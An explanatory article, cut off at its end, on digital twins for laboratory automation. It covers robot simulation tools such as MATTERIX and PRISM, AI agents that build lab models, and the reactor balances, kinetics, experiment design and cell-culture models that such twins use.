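A robot arm picking up a beaker from an arbitrary spot on a bench can miss, collide with something or let the beaker slip. Predicting these outcomes requires a model of shapes, forces and contact as well as record-keeping. Without such a model, engineers have to develop the movements on the real robot. Darvish and colleagues report that the successor to an earlier mobile robot chemist was built entirely in the laboratory, without simulation, and took three years.

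The MATTERIX toolkit uses NVIDIA's Isaac Sim to simulate solid objects. Each object has a three-dimensional shape, a mass and a friction coefficient. At every time step, Isaac Sim works out which surfaces touch and how the objects move as a result. Users can take objects from a library of common glassware, instruments and robots, or create new ones from video. Software reconstructs the shape from the video, but the user has to enter the mass.

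MATTERIX represents liquids and powders as many particles. The software moves the particles at each time step and then shifts them until the density of the liquid is constant again. This method allows long time steps, so the simulation can keep up with a real robot.

A physics engine of this kind can predict that a beaker will fall off a table, but it has no representation of a heater being switched on. Darvish and colleagues therefore added what they call a semantics engine. It extends the physical state of the scene, $x$, with continuous quantities $s$, such as temperatures and concentrations, and with yes-or-no facts $l$, such as whether the heater is on. All three change together in response to the robots' and instruments' actions $a$:

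$$y = (x, s, l), \qquad y(t+1) = G\big(y(t), a(t)\big)$$

For example, when a pipette picks up a tip, the physics engine moves the pipette into the tip, and the semantics engine records the tip as loaded. The physics engine then moves the two together. When a protocol step draws up liquid, the semantics engine lets the tip fill only if its end is below the liquid's surface.

Temperatures follow an energy balance. For an object of mass $m$ and specific heat capacity $C$,

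$$m C \frac{dT}{dt} = \sum \dot{Q}$$

where the $\dot{Q}$ terms are the rates at which heat flows in from a heater or a touching object and out to the air. MATTERIX treats each object as having a single temperature throughout, so it cannot show a beaker that is hot at the bottom and cool at the top. These calculations add little to the cost of a simulation. In a test with 4,096 copies of a scene running in parallel, they slowed it by 3.42%.

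For reactions, the user specifies the reactants, the products and the parameters of a rate constant $k$ that rises with temperature:

$$k = A \exp\!\left(-\frac{E_a}{RT}\right)$$

Here $E_a$ is the activation energy, $R$ is the gas constant and $A$ sets the overall scale. The user also sets a temperature range outside which the reaction stops. In one simulated experiment with a range of 30 to 70 °C, a robot put a beaker on a hot plate after about 8 seconds and the reaction began at 11.4 seconds. It stopped at about 1,640 seconds, roughly ten minutes after the heater was turned off. A real reaction would slow gradually as it cooled. The parameters are chemists' estimates, and Darvish and colleagues say the results are meant to confirm that a workflow brings the right substances together under suitable conditions, not to be quantitatively accurate.

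MATTERIX matches the simulated scene to a real bench using a camera and FoundationPose, a vision model that estimates an object's position and orientation. FoundationPose needs a three-dimensional shape to compare with the image, and the twin already contains one for every object. It tries many orientations, refines each and keeps the one with the best score. The twin then places the object there, the simulated robot plans its movement, and the real robot copies that movement step by step.

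### How MATTERIX did on real robots

In the first set of trials, the robot used the camera to find a beaker, picked it up and placed it on a hot plate. It succeeded in 9 of 12 attempts. In two of the failures it picked up the beaker incorrectly, and in the third it misplaced it. Darvish and colleagues attribute the failures to several causes, including errors in the estimated position, imperfect camera calibration and differences in size between the real objects and their models.

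The robot also poured water from one beaker into another and succeeded in 9 of 10 attempts. Its one failure began with a large error in the estimated position of the beaker, which then slid in the gripper. Both success rates are imprecise because there were so few trials, with 95% confidence intervals of about 47% to 91% for picking and placing and about 60% to 98% for pouring. These rates describe how well the robot's programs transferred to the real bench. Judging the twin's predictions would also require the success rates for the same attempts in simulation.

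In one unexpected case, the simulated beaker fell off the table while the real one stayed on it, because the simulated table was the wrong size. In a test of an AI agent, this would be a false fail, a task that the agent fails on the twin but passes in the real laboratory. The error was unrelated to the difficulty of simulating liquids, and measuring the real table could have prevented it.

In the pouring trials, the real robot poured an average of 59.6 ± 7.9 mL and the simulated one 61.3 ± 4.4 mL. The real beaker started with 101.77 mL and the simulated one with 100 mL, so it is fairer to compare the fractions poured, about 59% and 61%. If the ± figures are standard deviations, the average of the ten real pours is uncertain by about 2.5 mL, so the two averages are consistent.

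The real pours, however, varied almost twice as much as the simulated ones. A chemist could use this simulation to estimate roughly how much water a pour delivers, but it would be misleading about how often a pour falls below 50 mL. If both sets of pours followed a normal distribution, about 11% of real pours would fall below 50 mL, compared with less than 1% of simulated ones.

The chemical comparison used a classroom reaction in which hydrogen peroxide turns iodide into iodine, which starch makes visible as a dark blue-brown colour. A robot then adds ascorbic acid (vitamin C), which turns the iodine back into iodide, and the colour fades. Darvish and colleagues followed the real reaction with a scale and a camera. The simulation had the steps in the right order, but its first reaction was faster than the real one, so a protocol that took its waiting time from the simulation might add the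 ascorbic acid too early. The researchers suggest correcting the simulation's parameters with data from the real experiment as it runs.

In a final demonstration, a robot arm loaded a rack of tips, a reservoir and a dispensing rack into an Opentrons OT-2, which then began to dispense liquid. The engineers had developed the arm's movements entirely in simulation and transferred them to the real arm without further training. The demonstration shows that such a transfer is possible, but it doesn't show how often it would work.

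### Building the scene from photographs

A laboratory can contain dozens of instruments, and someone has to build the models of them. In *Self-Building Labs*, Bai, Zhao and colleagues (2026) give much of this work to an AI agent running on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The user supplies photographs of the laboratory, the addresses of the instruments' software interfaces and, if available, the instruments' model numbers.

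The agent first identifies each instrument and looks for an existing computer model of it. If there is none, it estimates the dimensions from the manufacturer's documents and objects of known size in the photographs. It divides the instrument into parts such as the frame, the housing and the door, and writes Python code that assembles them from simple shapes. Then it renders the result, compares the image with the photographs and corrects the proportions. Once the shape is good enough, the agent adds joints, so that a simulated door opens around the right axis and stops at the right angle. It also keeps a list of the dimensions it is unsure about.

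The agent arranges these models in a scene to match the layout in the photographs. To refine their positions, it moves a robot arm with a camera on its wrist to several viewpoints and records colour and depth. At each viewpoint it compares the real image with a rendered one and shifts the simulated equipment until the two images match. Each simulated instrument accepts the same commands as the real one, so the agent can switch from the twin to the laboratory by changing the address to which it sends commands. Another program polls the real instruments and updates their state in the twin.

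Geometry of this quality is good enough to plan how an arm should carry a plate across a room and to compare layouts. For a cramped glovebox, the system simulated 10,000 combinations of instrument position and grasp angle and selected a new position for one instrument.

Placing the plate into an instrument was harder. The clearance can be a millimetre or less, and small errors in the reconstructed shapes, the camera calibration and the grip can add up to more than that. The camera often can't see the edge of the plate during insertion, and even a clear image may not show whether the plate is resting on the rim of its holder or sitting inside it. Bai, Zhao and colleagues found that fine insertion became possible only once the robot could measure force and torque.

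The robot uses those measurements to fit the plate into the holder. It lines up the plate by camera and lowers it slowly until the sensor registers contact. If the plate is caught on the rim, the robot shifts it sideways until the force drops and continues downwards. Loading a liquid chromatograph built for human hands was harder, because the robot also had to release a spring-loaded lock, pull out a drawer and work out how far it had opened. The agent learned such movements by trial and error on the real equipment and saved them as ordinary scripts, because reasoning through every step was too slow for a chemical experiment.

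The twin was still useful, but the system also relied on other checks. In the main demonstration, the system prepared a 96-well plate with 236 commands to an Opentrons OT-2, then moved the plate between instruments in 19 robotic stages. Before the run, it tested the protocol in an Opentrons simulator that matched the robot's software version, then locked the file so that any change would be noticed. During the run, speed limits and force-triggered stops protected the equipment. Bai, Zhao and colleagues say that checks run on the twin are valid only for the geometry, instrument states and interactions that it represents. On another platform, an operator had to help the agent establish how deep a needle should go, because the agent could not determine this from the camera images.

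### Using simulation to revise a protocol

*PRISM* uses its digital twin to explain what went wrong in a protocol as well as to accept or reject it. Language models plan an experiment in plain English and then translate the plan into commands for a liquid handler, a robot arm, a plate sealer and several other instruments. The same control software that runs the real laboratory sends these commands to a simulated one in NVIDIA's Omniverse.

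To build the simulation, the researchers added joints and collision shapes to manufacturers' computer models of the robots. The simulation stops the run if it detects an unexpected collision, a plate missing from its expected position, or a position the arm cannot reach. It then describes the problem in English, naming the objects involved. The language model reads this message, revises the protocol and tries again.

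The main test was a quantitative polymerase chain reaction (qPCR), a routine procedure that copies a stretch of DNA and measures the amount by fluorescence. The plate must go into a thermocycler, which heats and cools it repeatedly, and later into a plate reader. Both machines must be open before the arm can insert the plate. Five of the six language models left out at least one of the commands to open them.

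GPT-5 produced a valid protocol on the first attempt. Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro needed two simulated runs, because after one error message they also found and fixed the same mistake elsewhere in the protocol. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash needed three, because they corrected only the instance the message described. All these models date from 2025, and newer ones may not make this mistake.

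In a separate test, the researchers examined whether a model could find its own errors without the simulation. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a flawed plan that would have put two plates in the plate reader at once. When asked to review its work, the model noticed the conflict and moved the first plate elsewhere. That blocked a position it needed later, which it fixed on a further review. It then declared the protocol ready, although the arm would still have pushed plates into closed machines and held some of them the wrong way round. The model had reasoned well about where each plate was, but it had missed errors that a physical simulation detects immediately. The test covered only one model and one difficult plan, so the size of the simulation's benefit is uncertain.

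The researchers ran one of the generated qPCR protocols on real equipment without human intervention. The test wells gave a signal and the control wells did not, and the readings were consistent with those from the same experiment done by hand. A longer cell-staining protocol passed the simulation on the first attempt with every model, but the laboratory lacked the equipment to run it.

PRISM's simulation leaves out liquids, chemistry and biology. On its third run, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite passed every check with a protocol that left the seal on the plate during the fluorescence measurement. The sealed plate fit into the reader, so nothing collided, but the readings would have been wrong. A researcher noticed the omission and had to write the error message by hand.

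Setty and colleagues' AEGIS, which shares several authors with PRISM, addresses such mistakes with written rules. Under one of its 22 rules, a tip that has touched a DNA sample must not touch the control well meant to contain no DNA. A vendor's simulator accepts a protocol that breaks this rule, because every movement and volume in it is possible. AEGIS gives the rules and the protocol's code to a language model, which looks for violations before the run.

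In a test on 24 protocols, the best version of AEGIS scored 0.97 on a scale where 1 means it found every violation and raised no false alarms. The test covered only errors for which a rule already existed, so it does not show how AEGIS would handle unfamiliar ones. Eleven of the protocols came from Opentrons' own tutorials and protocol library and were supposed to be correct, but two of them reused tips in a way that broke the rules.

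## Modelling flow, heat and chemical reactions

After the robot has put the right liquids in the right place, a chemistry twin has to predict what happens to them. It uses a mass balance for each substance, an energy balance for the temperature and a rate law for each reaction. These equations, which chemical engineers use for industrial plants, also work for a tube less than a millimetre wide.

### Balances for a tank and a tube

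In a reactor, a mass balance has to subtract what reacts as well as what flows out. For a stirred tank, in which the liquid has the same composition everywhere,

$$V\frac{dc}{dt} = q\,(c_{\text{in}} - c) - V r$$

Here $V$ is the volume of liquid, $c$ is the concentration of the reactant in the tank, $c_{\text{in}}$ is its concentration in the feed, $q$ is the flow rate, and $r$ is the amount that reacts per litre per second. A closed flask or a well in a plate has no flow, so the balance reduces to $dc/dt = -r$.

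In a tube, the concentration also varies with the distance $z$ from the inlet:

$$\frac{\partial c}{\partial t} = -u\frac{\partial c}{\partial z} + D\frac{\partial^2 c}{\partial z^2} - r$$

The first term on the right describes liquid moving along the tube at speed $u$. The second describes the reactant spreading out along the tube, at a rate set by the dispersion coefficient $D$. It spreads mainly because liquid in the middle of the tube moves faster than liquid near the wall. If $D$ is small enough to ignore, each slice of liquid behaves like a closed flask on a conveyor belt, and its conversion (the share of the reactant that has reacted) depends only on how long it spends inside. This is the residence time:

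$$\tau = \frac{V}{q}$$

The reactor in RoboChem-Flex, an automated platform for light-driven reactions, holds about 3.9 mL. Pumping at 0.78 mL per minute gives a residence time of 5 minutes, and 0.26 mL per minute gives 15 minutes.

The type of reactor matters as much as the time. If the rate is proportional to the concentration, $r = kc$, the share of reactant left at the outlet is

$$\text{tube: } e^{-k\tau} \qquad\qquad \text{tank: } \frac{1}{1+k\tau}$$

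With $k\tau = 2.4$, the tube converts 91% of the reactant and the tank 71%. The tank converts less because the fresh feed mixes with liquid that has already reacted, which dilutes the reactant and slows the reaction.

The energy balance for the tank has the same structure:

$$\rho C_p V\frac{dT}{dt} = \rho C_p\, q\,(T_{\text{in}} - T) + (-\Delta H)\, r V - U A\,(T - T_{\text{wall}})$$

The left side is the heat that the liquid stores as its temperature $T$ changes, where $\rho$ is the liquid's density and $C_p$ is its heat capacity. The terms on the right are the heat that the flow brings in, the heat that the reaction releases, and the heat that escapes through the wall. $\Delta H$ is the reaction enthalpy, which is negative when the reaction gives off heat. $A$ is the area of the wall, and $U$ describes how easily heat passes through it.

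A tube 0.8 mm wide has about 80 times as much wall area per litre of liquid as a round flask 10 cm across, so its contents stay close to the temperature of the wall, and a twin can often treat that temperature as fixed. This assumption is riskier for a flask. For example, a reaction that releases 80 kJ per mole gives off 8 kJ per litre in a solution containing 0.1 moles of reactant per litre. If the solvent needs 1.8 kJ to warm one litre by 1 °C and no heat escapes, the liquid warms by a little over 4 °C, enough to change the reaction rate noticeably.

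### Predicting when the liquid arrives

RoboChem-Flex sends its reaction mixture through the tubing in small packets, so a twin has to predict when each packet enters and leaves the light. Bai, Zhao and colleagues gave this task to the AI agent that builds their laboratory twins. They supplied the platform's published description, photographs and the basic commands for each device, but withheld the existing control software. The agent modelled the platform's 28 fluid channels in about 90 minutes, then refined the model through trials on the real equipment.

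Optical sensors at the outlet of the liquid handler, the inlet of the reactor and the outlet of the reactor can tell liquid from gas. In the standard test, a packet of 650 microlitres of solvent travelled between two bubbles of nitrogen, so each sensor registered a change when the front of the packet passed and another when the tail passed. The model assumes that a boundary takes as long to travel between two sensors as the pump takes to displace a fixed volume $V_s$:

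$$\int_{t_1}^{t_2} q(t)\,dt = V_s$$

Five calibration runs gave a $V_s$ of 1.54 mL from the liquid handler to the reactor and 3.92 mL through the reactor. At 0.78 mL per minute, the predicted trip through the reactor takes 301.7 seconds. The model does not include friction or gas compression.

The agent then predicted twelve held-out transits that lasted 5 to 10 minutes, and every prediction was within 1.4 seconds of the observed midpoint. The twelve came from only four runs, and the front and tail of one packet share any error in the pump, so they are weaker evidence than twelve separate experiments. The errors also do not look entirely random, because all four transits in two of the runs took slightly longer than predicted, between 302.2 and 302.5 seconds. An error of about 0.2% would hardly matter for timing a reaction.

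In another test, the pump stopped for about 45 seconds while the packet was near the outlet. Liquid covered the outlet sensor for 94.48 seconds, and the model had predicted 94.60. This close match was easier to achieve because the prediction started from the packet that the first sensor had measured in the same run, and because the pause made up nearly half of the 94 seconds. Subtracting the pause leaves 49.28 seconds observed and 49.40 predicted. The test does support the assumption that the liquid stops when the pump stops, which could easily have been wrong, since compressed gas in the tubing could have kept pushing the liquid along.

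The agent also tried a more detailed model, in which the bubbles compress and the liquid resists being pushed. For a plug of liquid with length $L$ and viscosity $\mu$ in a tube of radius $a$, the resistance is

$$R_f = \frac{8\mu L}{\pi a^4}$$

Resistance depends on the fourth power of the radius, so a 5% error in the radius changes the resistance by about a fifth. On two held-out packets, both models had average errors of about 1.8 microlitres in the boundary positions, so the agent kept the simpler one. The detailed model could still be useful for comparing tubes of different widths, which the simple one cannot do without new calibration runs.

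All these tests used nitrogen and acetonitrile, a common solvent, with the lamp off. They validate the model's predictions of where the liquid is but provide no evidence about the chemistry, because nothing in the tubing was reacting.

### Rate laws and temperature

A rate law gives the reaction rate as a function of the concentrations. For two reactants A and B, it often has the form

$$r = k\, c_A^{\,a}\, c_B^{\,b}$$

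where $k$ is the rate constant. The exponents $a$ and $b$ have to come from experiments, because they need not match the numbers in the balanced chemical equation.

Many twins use a simpler law than the chemistry would suggest. Suppose the rate of the aldol condensation is proportional to the concentrations of benzaldehyde, acetone and sodium hydroxide. If there is far more acetone than benzaldehyde, its concentration barely changes during a run, and the catalyst's does not change either. The builder can then fold both into a single constant:

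$$r = k'\, c_{\text{benzaldehyde}}, \qquad k' = k\, c_{\text{acetone}}\, c_{\text{NaOH}}$$

This works until the optimiser changes the amount of acetone. A twin that stored only $k'$ would then wrongly predict the same rate as before.

Rate constants rise with temperature according to the Arrhenius equation, which MATTERIX also uses for its simulated reactions. Comparing two temperatures $T_1$ and $T_2$, in kelvin, gives

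$$\ln\frac{k_2}{k_1} = \frac{E_a}{R}\left(\frac{1}{T_1} - \frac{1}{T_2}\right)$$

Consider a reaction with $r = kc$, for which a laboratory has measured $k = 0.005$ per second at 40 °C and 0.015 per second at 60 °C. It wants to know what would happen at 80 °C. The activation energy is

$$E_a = \frac{8.314 \times \ln 3}{1/313.15 - 1/333.15} \approx 48\ \text{kJ/mol}$$

Putting this back into the equation gives a rate constant of about 0.040 per second at 80 °C. In a closed flask, or a tube without dispersion, the conversion after 60 seconds would be

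$$X = 1 - e^{-0.040 \times 60} \approx 91\%$$

The conversion would be 85% if the true rate constant were 20% lower, and 94% if it were 20% higher. An error of this size is easy to make. If each of the two measured rate constants has a random error of 10%, the predicted rate constant has an error of about 21% at 80 °C, but about 7% at 50 °C, which lies between the two measured temperatures. A reactor 4 °C warmer than its thermometer indicates would also shift the rate constant by about 20%.

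This calculation assumes that there is only one reaction. Suppose the product slowly breaks down, with a rate constant $k_s$ of 0.0005 per second at 60 °C and an activation energy of 120 kJ/mol. The yield of product after a time $t$ is then

$$Y = \frac{k}{k_s - k}\left(e^{-kt} - e^{-k_s t}\right)$$

At 60 °C, this lowers the yield after 60 seconds from 59% to 58%, a difference that would be hidden by a scatter of 2 points between repeat runs. At 80 °C, the breakdown is nearly 12 times faster, and the yield is 72% instead of 91%. If the laboratory measured only how much starting material had been used up, it would find the 91% conversion that the twin had predicted and might conclude that the twin was right.

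A side reaction that consumed the starting material would instead make conversion higher than predicted and yield lower. In either case, better measurements of the main reaction at 40 and 60 °C would not correct the prediction, because the error comes from a reaction missing from the model (a model discrepancy).

### Why several sets of parameters can fit the same data

The builder usually estimates rate constants and activation energies together, by searching for the values that bring the model's predictions closest to the measurements. If $y_i$ is the result of run $i$, $\phi_i$ stands for its conditions, $\theta$ for the unknown parameters and $f$ for the model's prediction, the best estimate is

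$$\hat{\theta} = \arg\min_{\theta} \sum_i \frac{\big(y_i - f(\phi_i, \theta)\big)^2}{\sigma_i^2}$$

Dividing by the variance $\sigma_i^2$ of each measurement gives precise measurements more weight. Laky and colleagues explain that this choice of parameters also makes the observed data most probable if the measurement errors follow a normal distribution with a known spread.

The search always returns an answer, but other values may fit the data equally well. In the aldol example, runs with a single concentration of acetone and of sodium hydroxide determine only the product $k\,c_{\text{acetone}}\,c_{\text{NaOH}}$. If somebody made up the sodium hydroxide solution at half the intended strength, half the true value of $k$ will fit perfectly, and more runs with the same solutions cannot reveal the mistake. Modellers call such a parameter structurally unidentifiable.

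More often, the data could separate the parameters in principle, but they are too noisy or were measured under conditions that are too similar. Suppose the laboratory had measured its rate constants at 58 and 62 °C instead of 40 and 60 °C. An activation energy of 60 kJ/mol, with a value of $A$ about 87 times larger, gives the same rate constant at 60 °C as an activation energy of 48 kJ/mol. At 58 and 62 °C the two versions differ by less than 3%, which an error of 10% would hide. The twin can use either version for predictions near 60 °C, but at 80 °C they differ by 29%.

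A similar problem would arise in fitting a rate constant to the light-driven reactions that Bai, Zhao and colleagues ran on RoboChem-Flex, separately from the transport tests. With the other conditions fixed, the ratio of the product's spectrometer signal to a reference signal was 0.356 after a residence time of 5 minutes, 0.344 after 10 and 0.360 after 15. The reaction may have almost finished by 5 minutes, in which case any larger rate constant would fit just as well, or scatter may have hidden a slow trend. The agent ran each condition only once, so the results cannot show which explanation is right.

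### Choosing the next experiment

Model-based design of experiments uses the model itself to find the runs that would tell the builder most about its parameters. The calculation starts with sensitivities, which describe how much each predicted measurement changes when one parameter changes slightly. For the conversion of the example reaction, the sensitivity to a relative change in $k$ is

$$\frac{\partial X}{\partial \ln k} = kt\, e^{-kt}$$

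This is largest when $t = 1/k$, or 25 seconds at 80 °C. If conversion scatters by 2 percentage points, one 25-second run determines $k$ to within about 5%. A two-minute run determines it only to within about 50%, because nearly all the reactant has gone by then whatever the exact rate. A laboratory that let every reaction run to the end, as chemists often do to get a good yield, would learn very little about rates.

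With several parameters, Pyomo.DoE, the open-source package that Laky and colleagues extended, puts the sensitivities into a matrix $Q$, with one row for each measurement and one column for each parameter. To fill in a column, it raises and lowers that parameter slightly and compares the model's predictions. The information from a proposed run, added to the information $M_0$ from earlier runs, is

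$$M = Q^{T}\, \Sigma^{-1} Q + M_0$$

where $\Sigma$ contains the variances of the measurements. This is the Fisher information matrix. Its inverse approximates the uncertainty of the parameters, including the extent to which an error in one can make up for an error in another. Each eigenvalue of $M$ measures the information about one combination of parameters, and an eigenvalue near zero means that the data hardly constrain that combination.

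The software then searches for the run that gives the best $M$, which requires a definition of "best". Suppose the rate constant of the main reaction is uncertain by 5% and that of the side reaction by 100%, so the eigenvalues of $M$ are $1/0.05^2 = 400$ and $1/1^2 = 1$. The laboratory can do one more run. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose a repeat at 60 °C would raise the 400 to 800 and leave the 1 unchanged, while a new run at 80 °C would raise the 1 to 1.8 and leave the 400 unchanged.

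| Criterion | Quantity it compares | Repeat at 60 °C | New run at 80 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| D-optimality | Product of the eigenvalues (higher is better) | 800 | 720 |
| A-optimality | Sum of the parameters' variances (lower is better) | 1.00 | 0.56 |
| E-optimality | Smallest eigenvalue (higher is better) | 1 | 1.8 |
| ME-optimality | Largest eigenvalue divided by the smallest (lower is better) | 800 | 222 |

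D-optimality selects the repeat because doubling even a large eigenvalue doubles the product. The main reaction would then be known to within 3.5%, but the side reaction would still be almost unknown. The other three criteria select the run at 80 °C.

D-optimality has nevertheless been the usual choice in software that passes the whole model to an optimiser as a set of equations, because its formula is easy to write down. No general formula exists for the eigenvalues of a matrix with more than four rows and columns. Laky and colleagues therefore used separate code to calculate the eigenvalues numerically and return them to the optimiser, along with the direction in which they would change.

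The method depends on the current parameter estimates, so a laboratory should alternate between fitting and designing instead of planning a whole campaign from a poor first guess. The method also assumes that the equations are correct. If the twin omits a side reaction, runs designed to refine its parameters are not chosen to reveal it. To test for a missing reaction, the builder can write rival models and choose the conditions under which their predictions differ most. The predictions with and without product breakdown differ by 1 point of yield at 60 °C and by 19 points at 80 °C, so one run at 80 °C, with a measurement of the product itself, would probably be enough to choose between the two models.

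### From a reaction network to a spectrum

Measuring more than one number per run is another way to separate competing explanations. Digital Twin for Chemical Science (DTCS), a platform that Berkeley Lab built around an X-ray instrument at its Advanced Light Source, predicts an entire spectrum. The instrument shines X-rays on a surface and measures the energies of the electrons that come off. Each chemical species on the surface produces peaks at characteristic energies, so the spectrum changes as the reaction proceeds.

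The platform starts from a reaction network, which is a list of the steps that might occur on the surface. For each species $i$,

$$\frac{dc_i}{dt} = \sum_j \nu_{ij}\, r_j$$

where $r_j$ is the rate of step $j$ and $\nu_{ij}$ is the number of molecules of species $i$ that the step produces, or uses up if it is negative. This is the mass balance for a closed flask, repeated for every species. In the simplest case, the predicted spectrum is then a sum of the peaks of all the species, each in proportion to its concentration:

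$$S(E, t) = \sum_i c_i(t)\, g_i(E)$$

Here $E$ is the energy and $g_i$ is the pattern of peaks from species $i$. The platform bases its spectra on quantum-mechanical calculations of electronic structure and describes reactions using thermodynamics and kinetics, according to the Qian Group, whose leader, Jin Qian, designed it.

DTCS can run this calculation in both directions. Its "forward loop" simulates spectra from a proposed network and compares them with the measured ones. Its "inverse loop" uses the measured spectra to infer reaction steps and rates that could have produced them. Qian and Crumlin note that a reaction network cannot be observed directly, but its behaviour over time affects spectra and performance measurements. The inverse loop is therefore a parameter-estimation problem, and again the solution may not be unique. If two species have overlapping peaks, a network that produces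 one may fit the spectrum as well as a network that produces the other.

The researchers tested DTCS on water at a silver surface. According to Berkeley Lab, the predictions matched established experiments and theory, and within minutes the platform could predict how, when and where species containing oxygen would appear on the silver. Berkeley Lab does not give the size of the error. This was also a fairly easy test, because Qian and Ethan Crumlin, who led the DTCS study, had already examined how water attaches to silver in *Initial steps in forming the electrode electrolyte interface* (2019), using quantum calculations and the same kind of X-ray measurement. Agreement with established results shows that the chain from network to spectrum works. A surface whose chemistry is still unknown would test whether the inverse loop can find the right mechanism.

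Even so, the speed is useful. Researchers usually collect as much data as they can at such an instrument and analyse it afterwards, which can take months. If they get an interpretation within minutes, they can change the temperature or pressure while the sample is still in place.

### Surrogate and hybrid models

All the models so far are mechanistic. Their equations describe physical processes, and their parameters have physical meanings. A surrogate model instead learns the relation between conditions and results from data.

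The difference is clearest outside the range of the data. At 40 and 60 °C, the example reaction reaches conversions of 26% and 59% after 60 seconds. A straight line through those two points, one of the simplest possible surrogates, predicts 93% at 80 °C, which by luck is close to the kinetic model's 91%. At 100 °C the line predicts 126%, which is impossible, while the kinetic model predicts 99.7%. A Gaussian process is a common surrogate that predicts each result from similar past ones and gives an uncertainty with it. Far from the data, its predictions typically return towards the data's average, here about 43%, but its uncertainty also becomes very wide, so the user can at least see that the predictions are unreliable.

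The colour-mixing project of Deucher and colleagues relies entirely on surrogate models. Three Gaussian processes predict the red, green and blue values of the photographed mixture, one for each value. Each recipe contains between 0 and 20 drops of each of four dyes, which makes 194,481 possible recipes. For each target colour, the software predicts the result of every recipe and proposes two: the closest match, and one that would explore where the models are less certain.

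The demonstration had four target colours and began with seven recipes, such as plain water and 20 drops of a single dye. One person acted as four researchers who took turns and pooled their results, and also searched for each colour separately without the others' data. Sharing clearly helped with one target, a dark red, probably because the search for an orange had already covered similar recipes. It made little or no difference for the other three. Another user's data seem to help a surrogate mainly when they come from similar conditions.

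Three of the four target colours were impossible to produce with these dyes. No recipe gave a value above 200 in any colour channel, but two of the targets required more than 250 for red. A mechanistic model based on light absorption could have revealed this problem early, because adding dye can only make a mixture darker. The Gaussian processes did not include this constraint and could even predict values outside the range of 0 to 255.

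Five photographs of the same mixture differed by only about 3 to 7 units, while samples varied by about 30 units, so better photographs would not have helped much. Most of the variation between samples must have come from the mixing or from changes between sessions, and no model of the recipe alone can predict it.

A surrogate can be very useful when data are plentiful. In an early example, Epps, Volk and colleagues fitted one to more than 1,000 syntheses of perovskite quantum dots, tiny crystals whose glow changes colour with their composition (*Accelerated AI development for autonomous materials synthesis in flow*, 2021). Their model also imitated failed syntheses and measurement noise. They used it to compare over 150 strategies for choosing the next experiment. This involved more than 600,000 simulated experiments, which would have taken the real equipment about seven and a half years.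 The simulations cost almost nothing, but they added no new information about the chemistry. A strategy could have done well by exploiting an error in the surrogate, so its lead would need to be confirmed on the real synthesiser.

Hybrid models combine known equations with a fitted part. One version keeps the mass balance and replaces the rate law with a surrogate $\hat{r}$:

$$\frac{dc}{dt} = -\hat{r}(c, T)$$

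As long as $\hat{r}$ is never negative and falls to zero when the reactant runs out, the predicted conversion cannot exceed 100%. It can still be badly wrong at 80 °C if all the data came from 40 to 60 °C, because the temperature dependence is in the fitted part. Another version keeps the whole mechanistic model and adds a fitted correction for its errors. The correction might account for product breakdown at 80 °C once the laboratory has run some experiments there, but it could not predict the breakdown beforehand.

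| Model | Data needed | Behaviour outside the data |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic | Few runs, if they are informative and somebody knows the mechanism | Often good, until a process that the equations leave out becomes important |
| Surrogate | Many runs, and more for each added variable: five values of each of four variables already make 625 combinations | Unreliable, and sometimes physically impossible |
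| Hybrid | Usually somewhere in between | Obeys the equations it contains, but the fitted part is as unreliable as any surrogate |

The main argument against using mechanistic models in a laboratory that changes its chemistry every week is that they take a lot of work to build. *The agentic age of predictive chemical kinetics* (2026) reports that software now automates many individual steps, but people still have to coordinate the tools and revise the model. It proposes that AI agents take over the planning and revising, and run experiments and calculations as needed. *A knowledge graph framework for digital twins of chemical processes* (Zhang, Zhang and Lapkin, 2026) describes a way to store models of chemical processes in a shared, structured form, so that software can assemble a new model from existing parts or search for one that suits the data. If the parts are sound, this could save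 a laboratory from deriving the balances again for each new reactor, though it would still have to measure the rate constants of each new reaction.

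## Modelling cell cultures and biological assays

A cell culture obeys the same balances as a chemical reactor, except that the cells carrying out the reaction also multiply. A digital twin of a culture therefore has to predict the number of cells as well as what they consume and produce. Small errors in the growth rate compound over time, so many of these twins refit their parameters during the experiment.

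### Growth, nutrients and oxygen

The usual starting point is the Monod equation. It relates the growth rate $\mu$ (new cells per gram of existing cells per hour) to the concentration $S$ of the nutrient that limits growth, often glucose:

$$\mu = \mu_{\max}\,\frac{S}{K_s + S}$$

$K_s$, the substrate concentration at which cells grow at half their maximum rate, is very low for *E. coli* on glucose. Hans, Haby and colleagues (2020), in *Automated Conditional Screening of Multiple Escherichia coli Strains*, fitted a model of glucose uptake to eight strains and got values between 0.03 and 0.08 g/L. With a $K_s$ of 0.05 g/L, cells grow at 99% of their maximum rate in 5 g/L of glucose and at 91% in 0.5 g/L. So they grow at nearly their maximum rate until the glucose is almost gone, then stop within minutes.

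In a fed-batch culture, a pump or robot adds concentrated nutrient during the run and nothing flows out. The balances for the cells $X$, the nutrient $S$, the product $P$ and the volume $V$ are

$$\frac{dX}{dt} = \mu X - \frac{F}{V}X \qquad\qquad \frac{dS}{dt} = -\frac{\mu}{Y}X + \frac{F}{V}(S_f - S)$$

$$\frac{dP}{dt} = (\alpha\mu + \beta)X - \frac{F}{V}P \qquad\qquad \frac{dV}{dt} = F$$

Here $F$ is the feed rate, $S_f$ is the concentration of nutrient in the feed, and $Y$ is the yield, the grams of cells that grow from one gram of nutrient. The parameter $\alpha$ sets how much product cells make as they grow, and $\beta$ sets how much they make whether or not they grow. The terms with $F/V$ account for dilution by the feed. Setting $F$ to zero gives a batch culture, in which the cells use only the nutrient present at the start.

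Oxygen needs its own balance, because it dissolves poorly and a dense culture can use up the dissolved supply in seconds:

$$\frac{dO}{dt} = k_La\,(O^* - O) - q_O X$$

$O^*$ is the concentration in liquid saturated with air, $q_O$ is the rate at which each gram of cells consumes oxygen, and $k_La$ describes how quickly oxygen enters the liquid. The two terms on the right balance almost immediately, so a twin can set the left side to zero:

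$$\frac{O}{O^*} = 1 - \frac{q_O X}{k_La\, O^*}$$

Kim, Krausch and colleagues (2022), in *Model predictive control and moving horizon estimation for adaptive optimal bolus feeding*, simulated 24 small reactors whose oxygen transfer coefficient, $k_La$, varied at random between 450 and 800 per hour. If each reactor held 10 g/L of cells that consumed 0.3 grams of oxygen per gram per hour, and saturated liquid contained 7.1 mg/L of oxygen, the best-aerated reactor would be at 47% of saturation and the worst at 6%. The worst would be below the minimum of 10 or 20% that Kim and colleagues set for their cultures. A twin that used one average $k_La$ for all the reactors would not show this difference between them.

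### Feeding the culture

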